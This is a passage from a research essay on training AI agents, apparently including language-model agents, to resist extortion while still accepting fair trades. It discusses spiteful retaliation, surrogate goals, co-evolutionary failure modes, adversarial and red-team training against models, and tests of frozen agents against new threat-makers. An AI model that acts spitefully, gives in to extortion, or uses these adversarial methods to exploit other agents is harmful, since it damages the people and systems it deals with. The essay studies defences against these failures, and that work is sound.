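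Successful deterrence then hides mistakes in an agent's policy. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that settle into cooperation because each would punish a single defection forever, a policy called grim trigger. Since nobody defects, the punishment is never carried out, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. Similarly, an agent that had deterred threats by retaliating would no longer need to retaliate, so its retaliation could be ten times more destructive than deterrence requires without lowering its score.

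Occasional random threats correct only part of this. If they arrive in 2% of encounters and retaliating lowers the agent's score by 5 each time, its average score falls by 0.1 per encounter, and selection can act on that difference. But the agent's score doesn't include the harm to the threat-maker, so training puts no pressure on the agent to limit it.

Agents trained on human demonstrations could also learn to be vengeful. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on revenge which found that people retaliate even against partners they know they won't meet again, and judge punishments more by whether they fit the offence than by whether they prevent further offences.

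Their main remedies follow from these causes. When candidate models interact during training, developers should select them by absolute rather than relative performance. They could also reward agents for benefiting others, replace zero-sum tasks with tasks that teach the same skills, filter spiteful examples out of human data, and search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spite in them. This last remedy most directly addresses punishments that ordinary training never tests. Games like Chicken also need care, because a player gains by seeming willing to accept a crash.

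Developers want agents to punish sometimes, which makes unwanted punishment harder to identify. One possible test is whether an agent retaliates against a stranger when nobody else will find out. Such retaliation can't deter anyone, but an agent that had committed in advance to always retaliating, as a deterrent, would also do it.

Macé and colleagues accept that a less spiteful AI may be easier to exploit, since competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know what determines the AI's preferences, or may have fixed their own commitments beforehand. They also think reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and people have less reason to protect such an AI's bargaining position. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than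 to harm.

The first part of that reply is weaker in co-training, which works only if threat-makers respond to how the agent behaves. But an agent doesn't need spite to resist threats. Removing retaliation in the example above lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third. This makes it profitable to threaten an agent that gives in half the time and had relied on retaliation instead of refusal, but threatening an agent that never gives in remains unprofitable.

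### Extortion in small and large populations

Relative advantage also matters more when few agents compete. In a population of two, the agent that outscores the other spreads, even if both do badly. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* studies this effect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using simulations and a mathematical model of evolution. It finds that extortioners persist in small populations but play only a temporary role in large ones.

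Large populations tend to move through a cycle that starts with unconditional defectors. Extortioners do as well against defectors as defectors do against each other, so they can spread by chance. Two extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff from each other, and a player that gives in to them earns more than that. This lets in compliant strategies, which cooperate fully with one another and ensure that their user never earns more than its partner. Unconditional altruists can then spread by chance among the compliant players, because everyone is already cooperating. Defectors return because they can profit from the altruists.

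Without extortioners, average payoffs in the simulations were lower at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Extortion helped because giving in to it meant cooperating, which produces a gain for both players to share.

A payment to a threat-maker produces nothing, so there is no similar reason to welcome threats in co-training. The warning about altruists applies better. Among strategies that behave identically while everyone cooperates, some may be exploitable and others not, and selection doesn't distinguish them until an exploiter arrives.

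### Evolving agents against a hostile coalition

In these models every player can extort. *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to co-training because it has dedicated aggressors. Ten players each start with a popularity of 100 and divide their tokens in every round. Tokens they keep protect them, tokens they give to others make the recipients more popular, and tokens they use to attack steal popularity. Two of the ten follow a fixed script. They keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other, and then attack the weakest outsider together. They can ruin the other eight players if those eight fail to coordinate.

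Kretchmer and Crandall evolved the other players over 200 generations, always with the two aggressors present. They varied the rest of the group, using random members of the population, exact copies of the player being evaluated, or a mixture. The table gives results for players without the added abilities to chat or feel "fear". An aggressor counts as eliminated if its popularity ends below 5.

| Companions during training | Final popularity with aggressors | Tokens kept with aggressors | Aggressors eliminated | Final popularity without aggressors |
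|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81 | 81% | 96% | 123 |
| Half copies | 136 | 48% | 96% | 240 |
| Copies only | 149 | 44% | 93% | 283 |

Players from all three kinds of training defeated the coalition, but with very different losses. Players that had evolved among random companions hoarded their tokens, which starved the aggressors and left everyone poorer. Players that had evolved among copies counter-attacked together and then made one another richer. Attacks took only about 4% of their tokens.

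Counter-attacking protects everyone, including players that contribute nothing, so it is a public good, as is refusing a threat-maker that can't tell its targets apart. Among copies, the benefit goes to the same strategy that does the counter-attacking. Being able to chat raised the popularity of players trained among copies from 149 to 181 when aggressors were present, while the fear mechanism alone made little difference.

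The aggressors never learned and made no demands, so nothing could deter them and the players could stop them only by destroying them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether refusal ends threats, but it does show that defences built against one opponent can fail against another. When Kretchmer and Crandall mixed the evolved players with programs tuned to imitate people, some of the human-like programs grew powerful and then wiped the others out. The evolved players often couldn't stop them because they had never met an aggressor that started out friendly.

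### When an arms race levels off

Biologists have studied the same question in predators, parasites and their victims. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, describe three patterns. In the first, exploiter and victim race along a single scale, such as poison against resistance. In the second, the victim keeps changing in new ways and the exploiter follows. In the third, existing types rise and fall in turn because exploiters specialise in whichever type of victim is common.

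An arms race along one scale can settle into an equilibrium, drive one side extinct, or turn into cycles if extreme traits reduce fitness too much. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* likewise says that escalation can't always continue, because it reduces fitness more and more and runs into physical limits. Brockhurst and colleagues describe laboratory bacteria and a virus that escalated for a long time, after which specialised types began replacing one another, apparently because resistance had come to reduce the bacteria's fitness substantially. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the same pair showed this turnover from the start.

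Escalation can also stop because one side gets too far ahead. *Taricha* newts carry a poison, and in some places the garter snakes that eat them have evolved such extreme resistance that the poison no longer affects which snakes survive. According to *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, the newts there don't respond with more poison. If resistance harms the snakes enough in other ways, they might eventually lose it.

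The threat game contains both a race and a chase. The race runs along one scale, as threat-makers find ways to lose less by threatening and agents give in less often. An agent that never gives in is in the position of the resistant snakes, as long as the threat-maker loses something by doing harm. Refusal can then decay through drift, much as the snakes might lose their resistance. In the chase, threat-makers search for new kinds of threat, such as the implicit extortion described earlier. This has no obvious end, since an agent can't refuse a threat it doesn't recognise.

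Unequal stakes affect which side keeps up in an arms race. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* discusses the life–dinner principle, under which selection should act more strongly on prey because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. The trained agent also has more at stake than the threat-maker, but when it is rewarded per encounter, the higher stakes push it towards giving in to threats.

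Threats don't always become rarer when carrying them out hurts the threat-maker more. Abou Chakra and colleagues' simpler model has a balance point between retaliating parasites and ordinary ones. If parasites lose more eggs by retaliating, retaliators are more common at that point, because hosts become more willing to reject a first egg and only retaliators can get them to accept a later one. The population never stays at the balance point, though, because its cycles keep growing, and in a finite population one type would probably die out.

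A rich environment doesn't guarantee endless new strategies either. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models wrote programs that fought one another in Core War, a game flexible enough to run any computation. As each new program faced a growing archive of past opponents, the programs converged towards one general-purpose way of playing.

### Limiting the damage with surrogate goals

Some threat-makers will carry out threats however the arms race develops, either because they lose nothing by causing harm or because they are still learning. Surrogate goals are meant to make those threats harmless. Baumann proposes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an agent come to care strongly about preventing something meaningless, such as the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If a threat-maker threatens to create the sphere and the agent refuses, carrying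 out the threat produces only the sphere.

The deterrence threshold stays the same if threat-makers lose as much by carrying out the substitute threat as by carrying out the original. The agent can still lose resources by giving in, and threat-makers can still use what they collect to grow stronger. But in the toy game, an agent that always refuses and meets random threats in 2% of encounters loses an average of 0.6 per encounter. Its owner would lose nothing if all those threats were against the substitute.

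Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn the same amount of money, and compared four methods for making a model treat the two alike. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked well, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context. This procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the model's choices by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with more than 10 for a simple instruction without step-by-step reasoning.

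The researchers used a fresh context partly because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in. Co-training would create the same problem. If the reward counts only real harm, the agent learns to ignore threats to burn money, and threat-makers return to the original kind of threat. To prevent this, the reward would have to count burned money as a loss of 30 too.

The tests used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and allowed them only to give in or refuse. Some models had been so unwilling to give in that the researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied answers. No threat-maker took part, so the tests don't show whether one would accept the substitute. A threat-maker would have to believe that the agent really cares about the substitute, and a spiteful one might insist on hurting the owner. Baumann adds that the substitute must remain about as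 attractive to threaten as the original when circumstances change, and that agents with overlapping interests would have to coordinate their choices of substitute.

An agent can combine a surrogate goal with refusal, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first. Threat-makers may punish an agent for committing never to pay, to discourage others from doing the same. With the surrogate goal already in place, that punishment should fall on the substitute too.

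## Collapse into narrow equilibria, and how to prevent and detect it

Co-training can also fail when threat-makers invent nothing new. The agent may forget how to refuse, or learn to refuse only the threat-makers it has met, even though its training records look excellent.

Computer scientists know these failures from co-evolutionary algorithms, which evolve two populations against each other. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) traces the approach to Hillis, who in 1990 evolved sorting procedures alongside lists that were hard to sort, so that each population would keep the other improving. His results were good, but later researchers found that such populations often cycle through the same solutions, specialise too narrowly or stop improving.

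### Signs in the training records

| Failure | What the records show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal decays once threats have stopped | Threats and losses stay near zero, then both jump | Present stored threats without training on the answers |
| The two sides cycle | Payments rise, threats follow, both fall, and it starts again | Match each agent with earlier threat-makers |
| One side wins completely | All members of a population get the same score | Log the spread of scores as well as the average |
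| The agent refuses only familiar threat-makers | Nothing unusual | Train new threat-makers against it |
| All the agents become copies of one | Candidates answer every threat alike | Compare their answers to stored threats |

Decay is hard to notice because threats are rare. If 2% of encounters contain a random threat, 1,000 encounters contain about 20. An agent that pays a fifth of the time will pay in about 4 of those, but about 9% of the time it will pay in 7 or more, which is roughly the average for an agent at the deterrence threshold. Testing on 400 stored threats reduces the standard error to two percentage points, which is enough to tell the two agents apart.

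When one side wins so completely that every member of a population gets the same score, selection can't favour any of them. Co-evolution researchers call this disengagement. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, demonstrated it with two populations of 25 strings, each string 100 binary digits long. A string won a contest if it had more ones than its opponent. Random changes made ones more likely in the first population but not in the second, so the first sometimes got far enough ahead to win every contest. In one run the populations stayed disengaged for about 250 generations, and both drifted back towards the number of ones that random changes alone would produce.

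The threat game can disengage in two ways. If every agent pays, they all lose 10 per encounter and every threat-maker gains 10. If every agent refuses and nobody threatens, all the scores are zero. The developer wants the second outcome, but it has the usual consequences of disengagement, so the agents drift and the threat-makers stop getting better at threatening.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge measure disengagement as the difference between the two populations' average win rates. It runs from 0, when the sides are evenly matched, to 1, when one side wins every contest. If a payment counts as a win for the threat-maker and a refusal as a win for the agent, the measure reaches 1 when the agents always pay. Once threats stop, there are no contests to average, so the developer also has to log the threat rate.

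Cycles can arise when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) calls this intransitive superiority and studies it in simple games with numbers. A population can seem to improve at every step while returning to strategies it has already tried. In co-training, an agent learning to refuse small demands might forget how to refuse implicit extortion. Threat-makers would then return to implicit extortion, and the agent would forget how to refuse small demands as it relearned to refuse implicit extortion.

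Researchers often look for cycles by matching the best player of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations and shading a grid by who wins. Steady progress produces a smooth change of shade, and regular cycles produce diagonal bands. But Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found no regular bands in any of 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern, which some researchers had read as a sign of cycling. They found that random drift can produce the same pattern, so a developer also needs other evidence, such as a record of which kind of threat was succeeding at each point in training.

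The grid also needs to be adapted for threats, because a threat-maker saved after it had stopped making threats won't threaten a later agent, even one that would give in. The developer should therefore force the old threat-makers to threaten, or let them resume learning. With 50 saved generations, matching each agent with the threat-makers from its own and every earlier generation takes 1,275 matches.

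Overspecialisation does not show up in the training records. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an attempt by Gleave and other colleagues to repair an agent by training it further against an opponent that had learned to beat it. The agent learned to handle that opponent, but a newly trained one still beat it. The agent also became worse against ordinary opponents.

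### Archives and the replay trap

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep past opponents. Rosin and Belew's Hall of Fame (1997) stores the best member of each generation and tests later players against both stored and current opponents. As the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the test. If an agent faces ten current threat-makers plus the whole archive, and the archive gains one member per round, then after 90 rounds only a tenth of its opponents are current. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) reports that Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved robots to chase and evade each other, suspected that a growing archive would steadily reduce the pressure to beat current opponents.

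Recent work on language models limits the archive's share. *DACE* (2026) trains a defending model alongside a model that writes attacks, using a fixed number of new attacks and a fixed number of old ones in each batch. It estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f),

where s counts the attack's recent successes and f its recent failures. Both counts shrink by 1% to 10% per round. An attack that has failed ten times in a row has an estimate of 0.08. After ten rounds without another trial, with the counts shrinking by 10% each time, the estimate is back up to 0.18. The method removes an attack only when it is confident that the attack is harmless, so one lucky refusal isn't enough.

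Copying this design for threats would be a mistake if the agent still learns from per-encounter reward. A defender in safety training does better by refusing a harmful request as soon as it arrives, so replaying old attacks strengthens refusal. In the threat game, each replayed threat trains the agent to pay. If threats have fallen to 2% of encounters and the developer fills half of each batch with old ones to keep the agent in practice, threats make up 51% of its training. By the equation for p, the agent then moves towards paying about 25 times as fast. If it would have taken 10,000 encounters to slide past the deterrence threshold, it now takes about 400.

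Scoring the agent over many encounters isn't enough to keep it from learning to pay if the archive holds only recordings. A recorded threat keeps coming however often the agent refuses it, so paying is still the better policy if recordings make up too much of the training.

The archive should therefore hold threat-makers rather than threats, and the agent should learn only from the results of the outer loop:

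1. Save each threat-maker from the time when it was earning most, together with its costs and its learning rule.
2. In every round, draw a few from the archive and reset them so that they expect payment.
3. Let them adapt to each frozen candidate agent, alongside the current threat-makers.
4. Score the candidates only after that, and select on the score.

The agent now benefits from refusing archived threat-makers for the same reason it benefits from refusing new ones. If each archived threat-maker gives up after 22 refusals, including five in the procedure described earlier adds 110 encounters per candidate, or 880 per round for eight candidates. Recorded threats are still useful for measuring the agent and for computing the penalty for diverging from a reference model that refuses, because neither use rewards the agent for paying.

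### Adding best replies to earlier strategies

A more systematic method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. Applied to threats, it would work like this:

1. Start with a few strategies on each side, and play every agent against every threat-maker.
2. Use the results to choose a mixture of the existing strategies for each side, such as an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies.
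3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against the mixture of threat-makers, and a new threat-maker to do as well as possible against the mixture of agents.
4. Add both to the collection and repeat until new strategies bring no improvement.

In PSRO, each new strategy has to do well against a mixture of earlier ones, so it can't just exploit the latest opponent's habits. But PSRO searches for an equilibrium, and the threat game has one in which threat-makers always threaten and their targets always pay. If the collection starts with an agent that always pays and a threat-maker that always threatens, each is already the best reply to the other, and PSRO stops immediately.

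Even starting with better strategies may not help. Suppose a match lasts 100 encounters. Of the first two agents, one always pays and the other always refuses. Of the first two threat-makers, one never gives up and the other gives up after five refusals. The two sides take turns adding the best reply to an equally weighted mixture of the other side's strategies, starting with the agents. The first new agent refuses five times and then pays anyone still threatening. The first new threat-maker holds out for six refusals, the next agent refuses six times, and so on. By calculation, this continues until a threat-maker holds out for 61 refusals, when the agent's best reply becomes paying from the first threat.

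PSRO trains each new agent against fixed opponents. These opponents may react within a match, but they don't relearn how long to hold out once they face an agent that never pays. In co-training, step 3 should instead find the agent that scores best after new threat-makers have adapted to it.

League training keeps a large collection of current and past players whose goals differ. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, in such a league. Some players tried to beat everyone, while others only looked for weaknesses in the main players. In a league for threats, the players that look for weaknesses should again aim for profit rather than harm.

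*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes a related scheme for language-model agents. Attackers and defenders take turns evolving, and each is scored against all its opponents. Each side keeps every member that no other member matches or beats on all criteria at once. The choice of criteria would matter a lot for threats, because an agent that always pays could never drop out if one criterion were performance against a single threat-maker that never learns. Always paying is the best possible policy on that criterion.

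In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the new strategies in a form that people can interpret. That would suit this problem, because a developer could read a strategy to see whether the agent gives in after the sixtieth threat.

### Variety among the threat-makers

Czempin and Gleave tested how much a varied set of opponents helps. They started from self-play, in which an agent trains against itself. Self-play has produced world-class players of Go and other games, but earlier work found that an opponent trained against a self-play agent for 3% as long could sometimes beat it, for instance by falling over and curling into a ball.

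They trained agents against up to 80 opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze each agent and trained new adversaries to beat it. In Laser Tag, where two players tag each other with light beams, the agents trained for 25 million steps. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps to come out ahead on average against agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents.

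Training with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps in total, because every opponent trained for as long as the agent did. The protection was also temporary, since adversaries that kept training eventually beat these agents too. In a simpler game, where one player must work out which of two landmarks the other is guarding, two opponents protected the agent as well as sixteen did. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents required depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, rather than on how much the players can see and do.

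This is evidence that variety makes an agent harder to exploit, but not that variety teaches it to deter threats. Both games were zero-sum, so the adversaries gained whatever the agent lost and had no reason to stop exploiting it. When training against threats, varying the starting weights would also produce less variety than varying costs, demands and memories.

Selection can also reward rare strengths. Rosin and Belew's competitive fitness sharing assigns one point to each opponent and divides it equally among the agents that beat that opponent. Suppose eight agents all deter the same nine of ten threat-makers, and only one of them also deters the tenth, which uses implicit extortion. If each win counts as one point, that agent leads 10 to 9. With shared points, it scores 2.125 and the others score 1.125 each, so selection is much more likely to keep it.

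However, Cartlidge and Bullock found that sharing can stabilise a set of mediocre specialists that cover the game only as a group. This is a problem for a developer who deploys one agent, because that agent needs to refuse every kind of threat.

They recommend a different remedy for disengagement, which is to favour opponents that sometimes lose. An opponent that wins a share x of its contests, relative to the most successful opponent, gets the score

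2x/v − x²/v².

The setting v lies between 0.5 and 1, and the score peaks at x = v. With v = 0.75, the two populations of strings stayed engaged throughout a run. In co-training, this score could help decide which threat-makers to keep, since one that exploits some candidates but not others reveals the most about the candidates. But the threat-makers shouldn't learn from it, because one that always fails would score 0 instead of losing 5 each time, and refusal would no longer give it a reason to stop.

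Language-model attackers tend to produce a narrower range of attacks as they train. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out experiments to separate the possible causes. Freezing the defender should weaken the narrowing if the defender's adaptation causes it, and halving the learning rate should prevent it if oversized updates do. The attacker writes 16 attacks at a time for the same target behaviour and learns by comparing them with one another. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the comparison gives it nothing to learn from, which is a small-scale form of disengagement.

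*Peer Pressure* (2026), which evolves attackers and defenders of computer code, plans similar comparisons. Its variants freeze the attackers, freeze the defenders, remove the populations, or use four models without co-training. An experiment on threats needs one more variant, in which threat-makers keep threatening at a fixed rate whatever the agent does. If the agent learns to refuse those threats as well, it must have learned to do so for some reason other than deterrence.

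### Looking for weaknesses without self-sabotage

Outside zero-sum games, training one agent to find another's weaknesses can produce pure obstruction. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. The agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game because its training objective rewards it for hurting another agent. For example, a partner trained to lower a cook's score in a shared kitchen can stand in front of the plates. The cook learns nothing from this because no way of cooking would raise the score.

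Their method requires each adversary to be rational in the weak sense that its policy is the best reply to at least one policy the other player might follow. To enforce this, they give every adversary its own training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator anticipates how its behaviour will affect what the adversary learns, much as LOLA does, and acts so that the adversary becomes a problem for the victim. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

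In the cooking game Overcooked, the method attacked an agent that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, and found a partner with which the agent scored only 4.6. The agent had learned a convention in which both cooks move clockwise around each other, and the new partner moved counterclockwise. Relying on this convention is a real weakness that the agent could fix.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The first attack in the table searches for partners that another agent does well with but the victim does badly with, and the second searches for partners that lower the victim's score.

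| How the victim trained | Score in training | Under the first attack | Under the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Against rational adversaries that lower its score | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Against rational adversaries that seek out its avoidable losses | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Against unrestricted adversaries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The self-play agent failed under the first attack but looked safe under the second, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single kind of attack.

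The constraint excludes a threat-maker that harms the agent after being paid in a one-off encounter, because no agent's behaviour makes that worthwhile. It still allows one that threatens every time, since that is the best reply to an agent that always pays. An adversary rewarded for hurting agents that refuse would choose this policy and keep to it, and an agent trained against it would learn to pay. Rewarding the adversary for profit instead avoids this.

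The method may be more useful for producing threat-makers that differ from one another. A common diversity objective trains several pairs of players so that each player does well with its own partner and badly with players from other pairs. A developer could pair each threat-maker with an agent that gives in to it, and train the threat-maker to earn little from the agents in other pairs. The threat-makers should then develop different kinds of threat. Without the rationality constraint, they could meet the objective simply by turning down rewards they could easily get from those other agents.

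That kind of pretence occurred in Overcooked. In one small kitchen, pairs trained with an older diversity method scored 240 together but 1.25 with unfamiliar partners, because they blocked the plates. The gap between the scores made it look as if the pairs had learned very different strategies. Pairs trained with the rational version of the method scored 240 in both cases, so that kitchen had almost no variety to find.

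### Testing the finished agent against new threat-makers

Czempin and Gleave's evaluation adapts well to threats. After training, the developer freezes the agent and trains new threat-makers against it from scratch. These threat-makers should use learning algorithms not used in training, and their costs, demands and memories should cover a wider range than in training. Some should always carry out their threats, and some should be able to give gifts and make unannounced demands.

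The developer then trains identical threat-makers against two baselines, an agent that always pays and one that always refuses. If threat-makers don't learn to exploit the agent that always pays, they are too weak for the test to be informative. Training against the agent that always refuses shows how many threats remain when threats never earn anything.

For each agent, the developer records the threat rate, the payments and the harm, both while the threat-makers are learning and afterwards. These figures are a calculation for 1,000 encounters in the toy game after the threat-makers have adapted, with random threats in 2% of encounters if threatening is unprofitable:

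| Agent | Threat-maker's cost k | Threats | Lost in payments | Lost through harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 5 or 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 5 or 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 600 |
| Pays 10% of the time | 5 | 20 | 20 | 540 |
| Pays 10% of the time | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 27,000 |

Judged only at k = 5, the agent that pays 10% of the time looks slightly better than the one that always refuses, but at k = 0.5 it does far worse than if it had always paid. The developer should record payments and harm separately, because their total wouldn't show why.

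The test also has to run long enough. At k = 0.5, threatening this agent earns 0.55 on average, and a threat-maker needs about 130 threats before the profit stands out clearly from chance. At k = 1, threatening it earns only 0.1, and a threat-maker needs about 4,400. The agent could pass a shorter test just because the threat-makers hadn't yet learned that threatening it was profitable.

If 60 independently trained threat-makers all fail to profit, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of threat-makers drawn from the same mix would succeed. A new kind of threat or a better learning algorithm could still succeed, as M-FOS's success against LOLA illustrates. The result also applies only to the frozen agent, so if the deployed agent keeps learning from its encounters, the developer has to repeat the test with learning switched on.

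The test also cannot show that the agent recognises threats, because the baseline that always refuses passes easily, and it would refuse every fair offer too.

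## Teaching the difference between a threat and an ordinary bargain

Many ordinary dealings have the same form as a threat, in that something bad follows a refusal. Shops withhold goods from people who don't pay, landlords lock out tenants who stop paying rent, and doctors warn patients what will happen if they skip their medicine.

An agent trained only against threat-makers has no reason to treat threats and ordinary bargains differently. Every conditional demand in its training is a threat, so refusing all conditional demands earns the same score as refusing only threats. The broader rule is probably also easier to learn, because the agent only has to recognise the form of a demand. To keep the agent from learning that rule, the developer has to include demands it should accept, and needs some way to decide which those are.

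### Christiano's criterion

Readers of *Implicit extortion* asked how to distinguish extortion from other forms of trade. One noted that if neutral terms replace words like "manipulator" and "destructive action", the essay describes almost any kind of learning. Christiano suggested a possible definition, that you are worse off if others expect you to pay extortioners but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. He allowed that there might be better ones.

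The test doesn't compare paying with refusing once someone has made a demand. At that point paying is usually better in both cases, or nobody would pay. It compares two reputations. Let W_pay be the agent's average return once others have learned that it pays a certain kind of demand, and W_refuse its average return once they have learned that it refuses. Then the demand is

a threat if W_pay < W_refuse, and a trade if W_pay > W_refuse.

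In the toy game, W_pay is −10 and W_refuse is about 0, so the demand is a threat. An outer loop makes the same comparison when it scores agents after their opponents have adapted, so it can favour agents that refuse threats and accept trades without anyone labelling the demands, as long as training includes both threats and trades.

Another reader argued that carrying an umbrella is like giving in to a threat of getting wet. Christiano replied that people make threats because they expect the target to respond, whereas rain falls regardless of how anyone would respond. An agent that carries an umbrella stays drier and doesn't attract more rain, so carrying one is the better policy. Similar reasoning favours heeding an honest warning.

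### Hamburgers, storage units and tips

The same reader gave three cases where the distinction seemed unclear. A seller withholds a hamburger unless the customer pays $5. Someone threatens to lock a customer's storage unit unless the customer pays $60. A customer who doesn't tip every day may get a latte made with less care.

The hamburger is the easiest case. Suppose it is worth $8 to the customer and costs $5. A customer known to pay gains $3, and one known never to pay gets no hamburger. If the seller charges $7.90 instead, a customer known to pay that much still gains 10 cents, so this is a trade when the alternative is never buying. But if the seller would charge $5 to a customer known to refuse to pay more, being known to pay $7.90 loses the customer $2.90. A real trade can therefore still have an extortionate price, and the criterion has to specify the alternative to being known to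 pay.

Whether the storage unit demand is a threat depends on facts it leaves out, though the customer faces much the same choice either way. If the $60 is the agreed rent, the company let the unit because it expected payment, and it would never have rented to a customer known not to pay. If a stranger is adding the lock, a reputation for paying only leads to more locks. The company might also raise the rent after the customer has moved in. If it could easily find another tenant at the new price, a customer known to refuse would lose the unit. If it would have kept the old rent for a customer known to refuse, a reputation for paying causes the increase.

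Suppose an ordinary latte is worth 3 more to the customer than its price, a careful one 5 more and a careless one 1 more, and a tip costs 1. If the barista makes careful lattes for tippers and ordinary ones for everyone else, a known tipper ends up 1 better off than a known non-tipper. Now suppose the barista makes ordinary lattes for tippers and punishes others with careless ones, but stops punishing customers who will clearly never tip and makes them ordinary lattes too. A known tipper then ends up 1 worse off than a known non-tipper. In both cases, tipping improves today's drink by 2, so an agent that learns only from what follows each tip can't tell the two cases apart.

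Fair penalties raise a more serious problem. Suppose someone tells a thief to return a wallet or face the police. A thief known to comply loses the wallet, but one known never to comply might keep it if victims stopped bothering to report thefts. Christiano's criterion counts the demand as a threat because it hurts the thief, whether or not it is justified. An agent that applied the criterion only to its own payoff would try to become too much trouble to punish, so the developer has to decide separately which penalties the agent should accept.

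Another approach is to judge the speaker's intention. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives a rule for labelling the private notes of negotiating agents. A note about what happens if talks fail counts as a threat only if the agent plans to use that outcome as leverage. Preparing a fallback, predicting failure or describing a consequence that the system imposes doesn't count. A developer could label simulated threat-makers this way, but a deployed agent can't read the other side's notes. The rule also seems to treat it as a threat when a buyer tells a seller to lower the price or lose the sale, which is ordinary bargaining.

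### Training with threat-makers, traders and enforcers

These cases suggest training the agent with three kinds of counterpart, all of which adapt to it. The payoffs below are invented.

Threat-makers work as before. Traders offer the agent something worth 16 for a price of 10. A trader spends 1 to make an offer and earns 5 if the agent accepts, so it keeps making offers as long as the agent accepts more than one offer in five.

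Enforcers first give the agent something worth 16, then charge 10 for it and impose a penalty of 30 if the agent doesn't pay. Once billed, the agent has the same choice as in the toy threat, to pay 10 or lose 30. Enforcers learn which agents to serve, but they always penalize nonpayment. Refusing to pay can therefore teach them to stop serving the agent, but not to waive the penalty.

| Counterpart | What it learns | Agent's return if it is known to pay | Agent's return if it is known to refuse |
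|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker | Whether to threaten | −10 | −0.6 |
| Trader | Whether to make offers | +6 | 0 |
| Enforcer | Whether to serve the agent | +6 | 0 |

The −0.6 assumes random threats in 2% of encounters, as in earlier calculations. If the agent has already received something, that is a useful sign that a bill is legitimate. But some threat-makers should also begin with gifts, as in implicit extortion, so that the agent doesn't rely on this sign alone.

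### When refusing everything loses more than it saves

Suppose 20% of the agent's counterparts are threat-makers and 80% are traders. The table gives the average return per encounter after both have adapted:

| Agent's policy | From threats | From trades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every demand | −2.00 | +4.80 | +2.80 |
| Refuse every demand | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Refuse only threats | −0.12 | +4.80 | +4.68 |

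Compared with accepting everything, refusing everything saves 1.88 from deterred threats and loses 4.80 in missed trades. The balance tips when the share of threat-makers reaches

gain per trade / (gain per trade + saving per threat-maker) = 6 / (6 + 9.4),

or about 39%. If a trade is worth only 2 to the agent, the balance tips at 18%, and if it is worth 30, at 76%.

Telling threats from trades matters because a developer will probably include more threat-makers in training than the agent will meet after deployment. If half the training counterparts are threat-makers and no candidate agent can tell threats from trades, selection favours one that refuses everything. If only 1% of the counterparts it meets after deployment are threat-makers, that agent earns about 5.8 less per encounter than one that accepts everything. The developer can avoid this by recording returns from threat-makers and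 traders separately and requiring good results with both.

An agent that sometimes mistakes threats for trades, or trades for threats, can still do well. Suppose it gives in to a fifth of threats and refuses 5% of trades. With 20% threat-makers it earns 4.46, because threats remain unprofitable at k = 5 until the agent gives in to a third of them. A more suspicious agent that gives in to only 5% of threats but refuses 30% of trades earns 3.24. Even an agent that can't tell threats from trades at all could accept 30% of all demands, the limited probability discussed earlier, and earn 1.34.

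The agent no longer has room for error if threat-makers can learn which threats succeed. Suppose the agent gives in to a fifth of threats because one disguise in five always fools it. Threat-makers will learn to use that disguise every time, and the first agent's return will fall from 4.46 to 2.56. Training should therefore let threat-makers choose how to present their demands, and the developer should measure how often the agent gives in to threats that use the most successful disguise.

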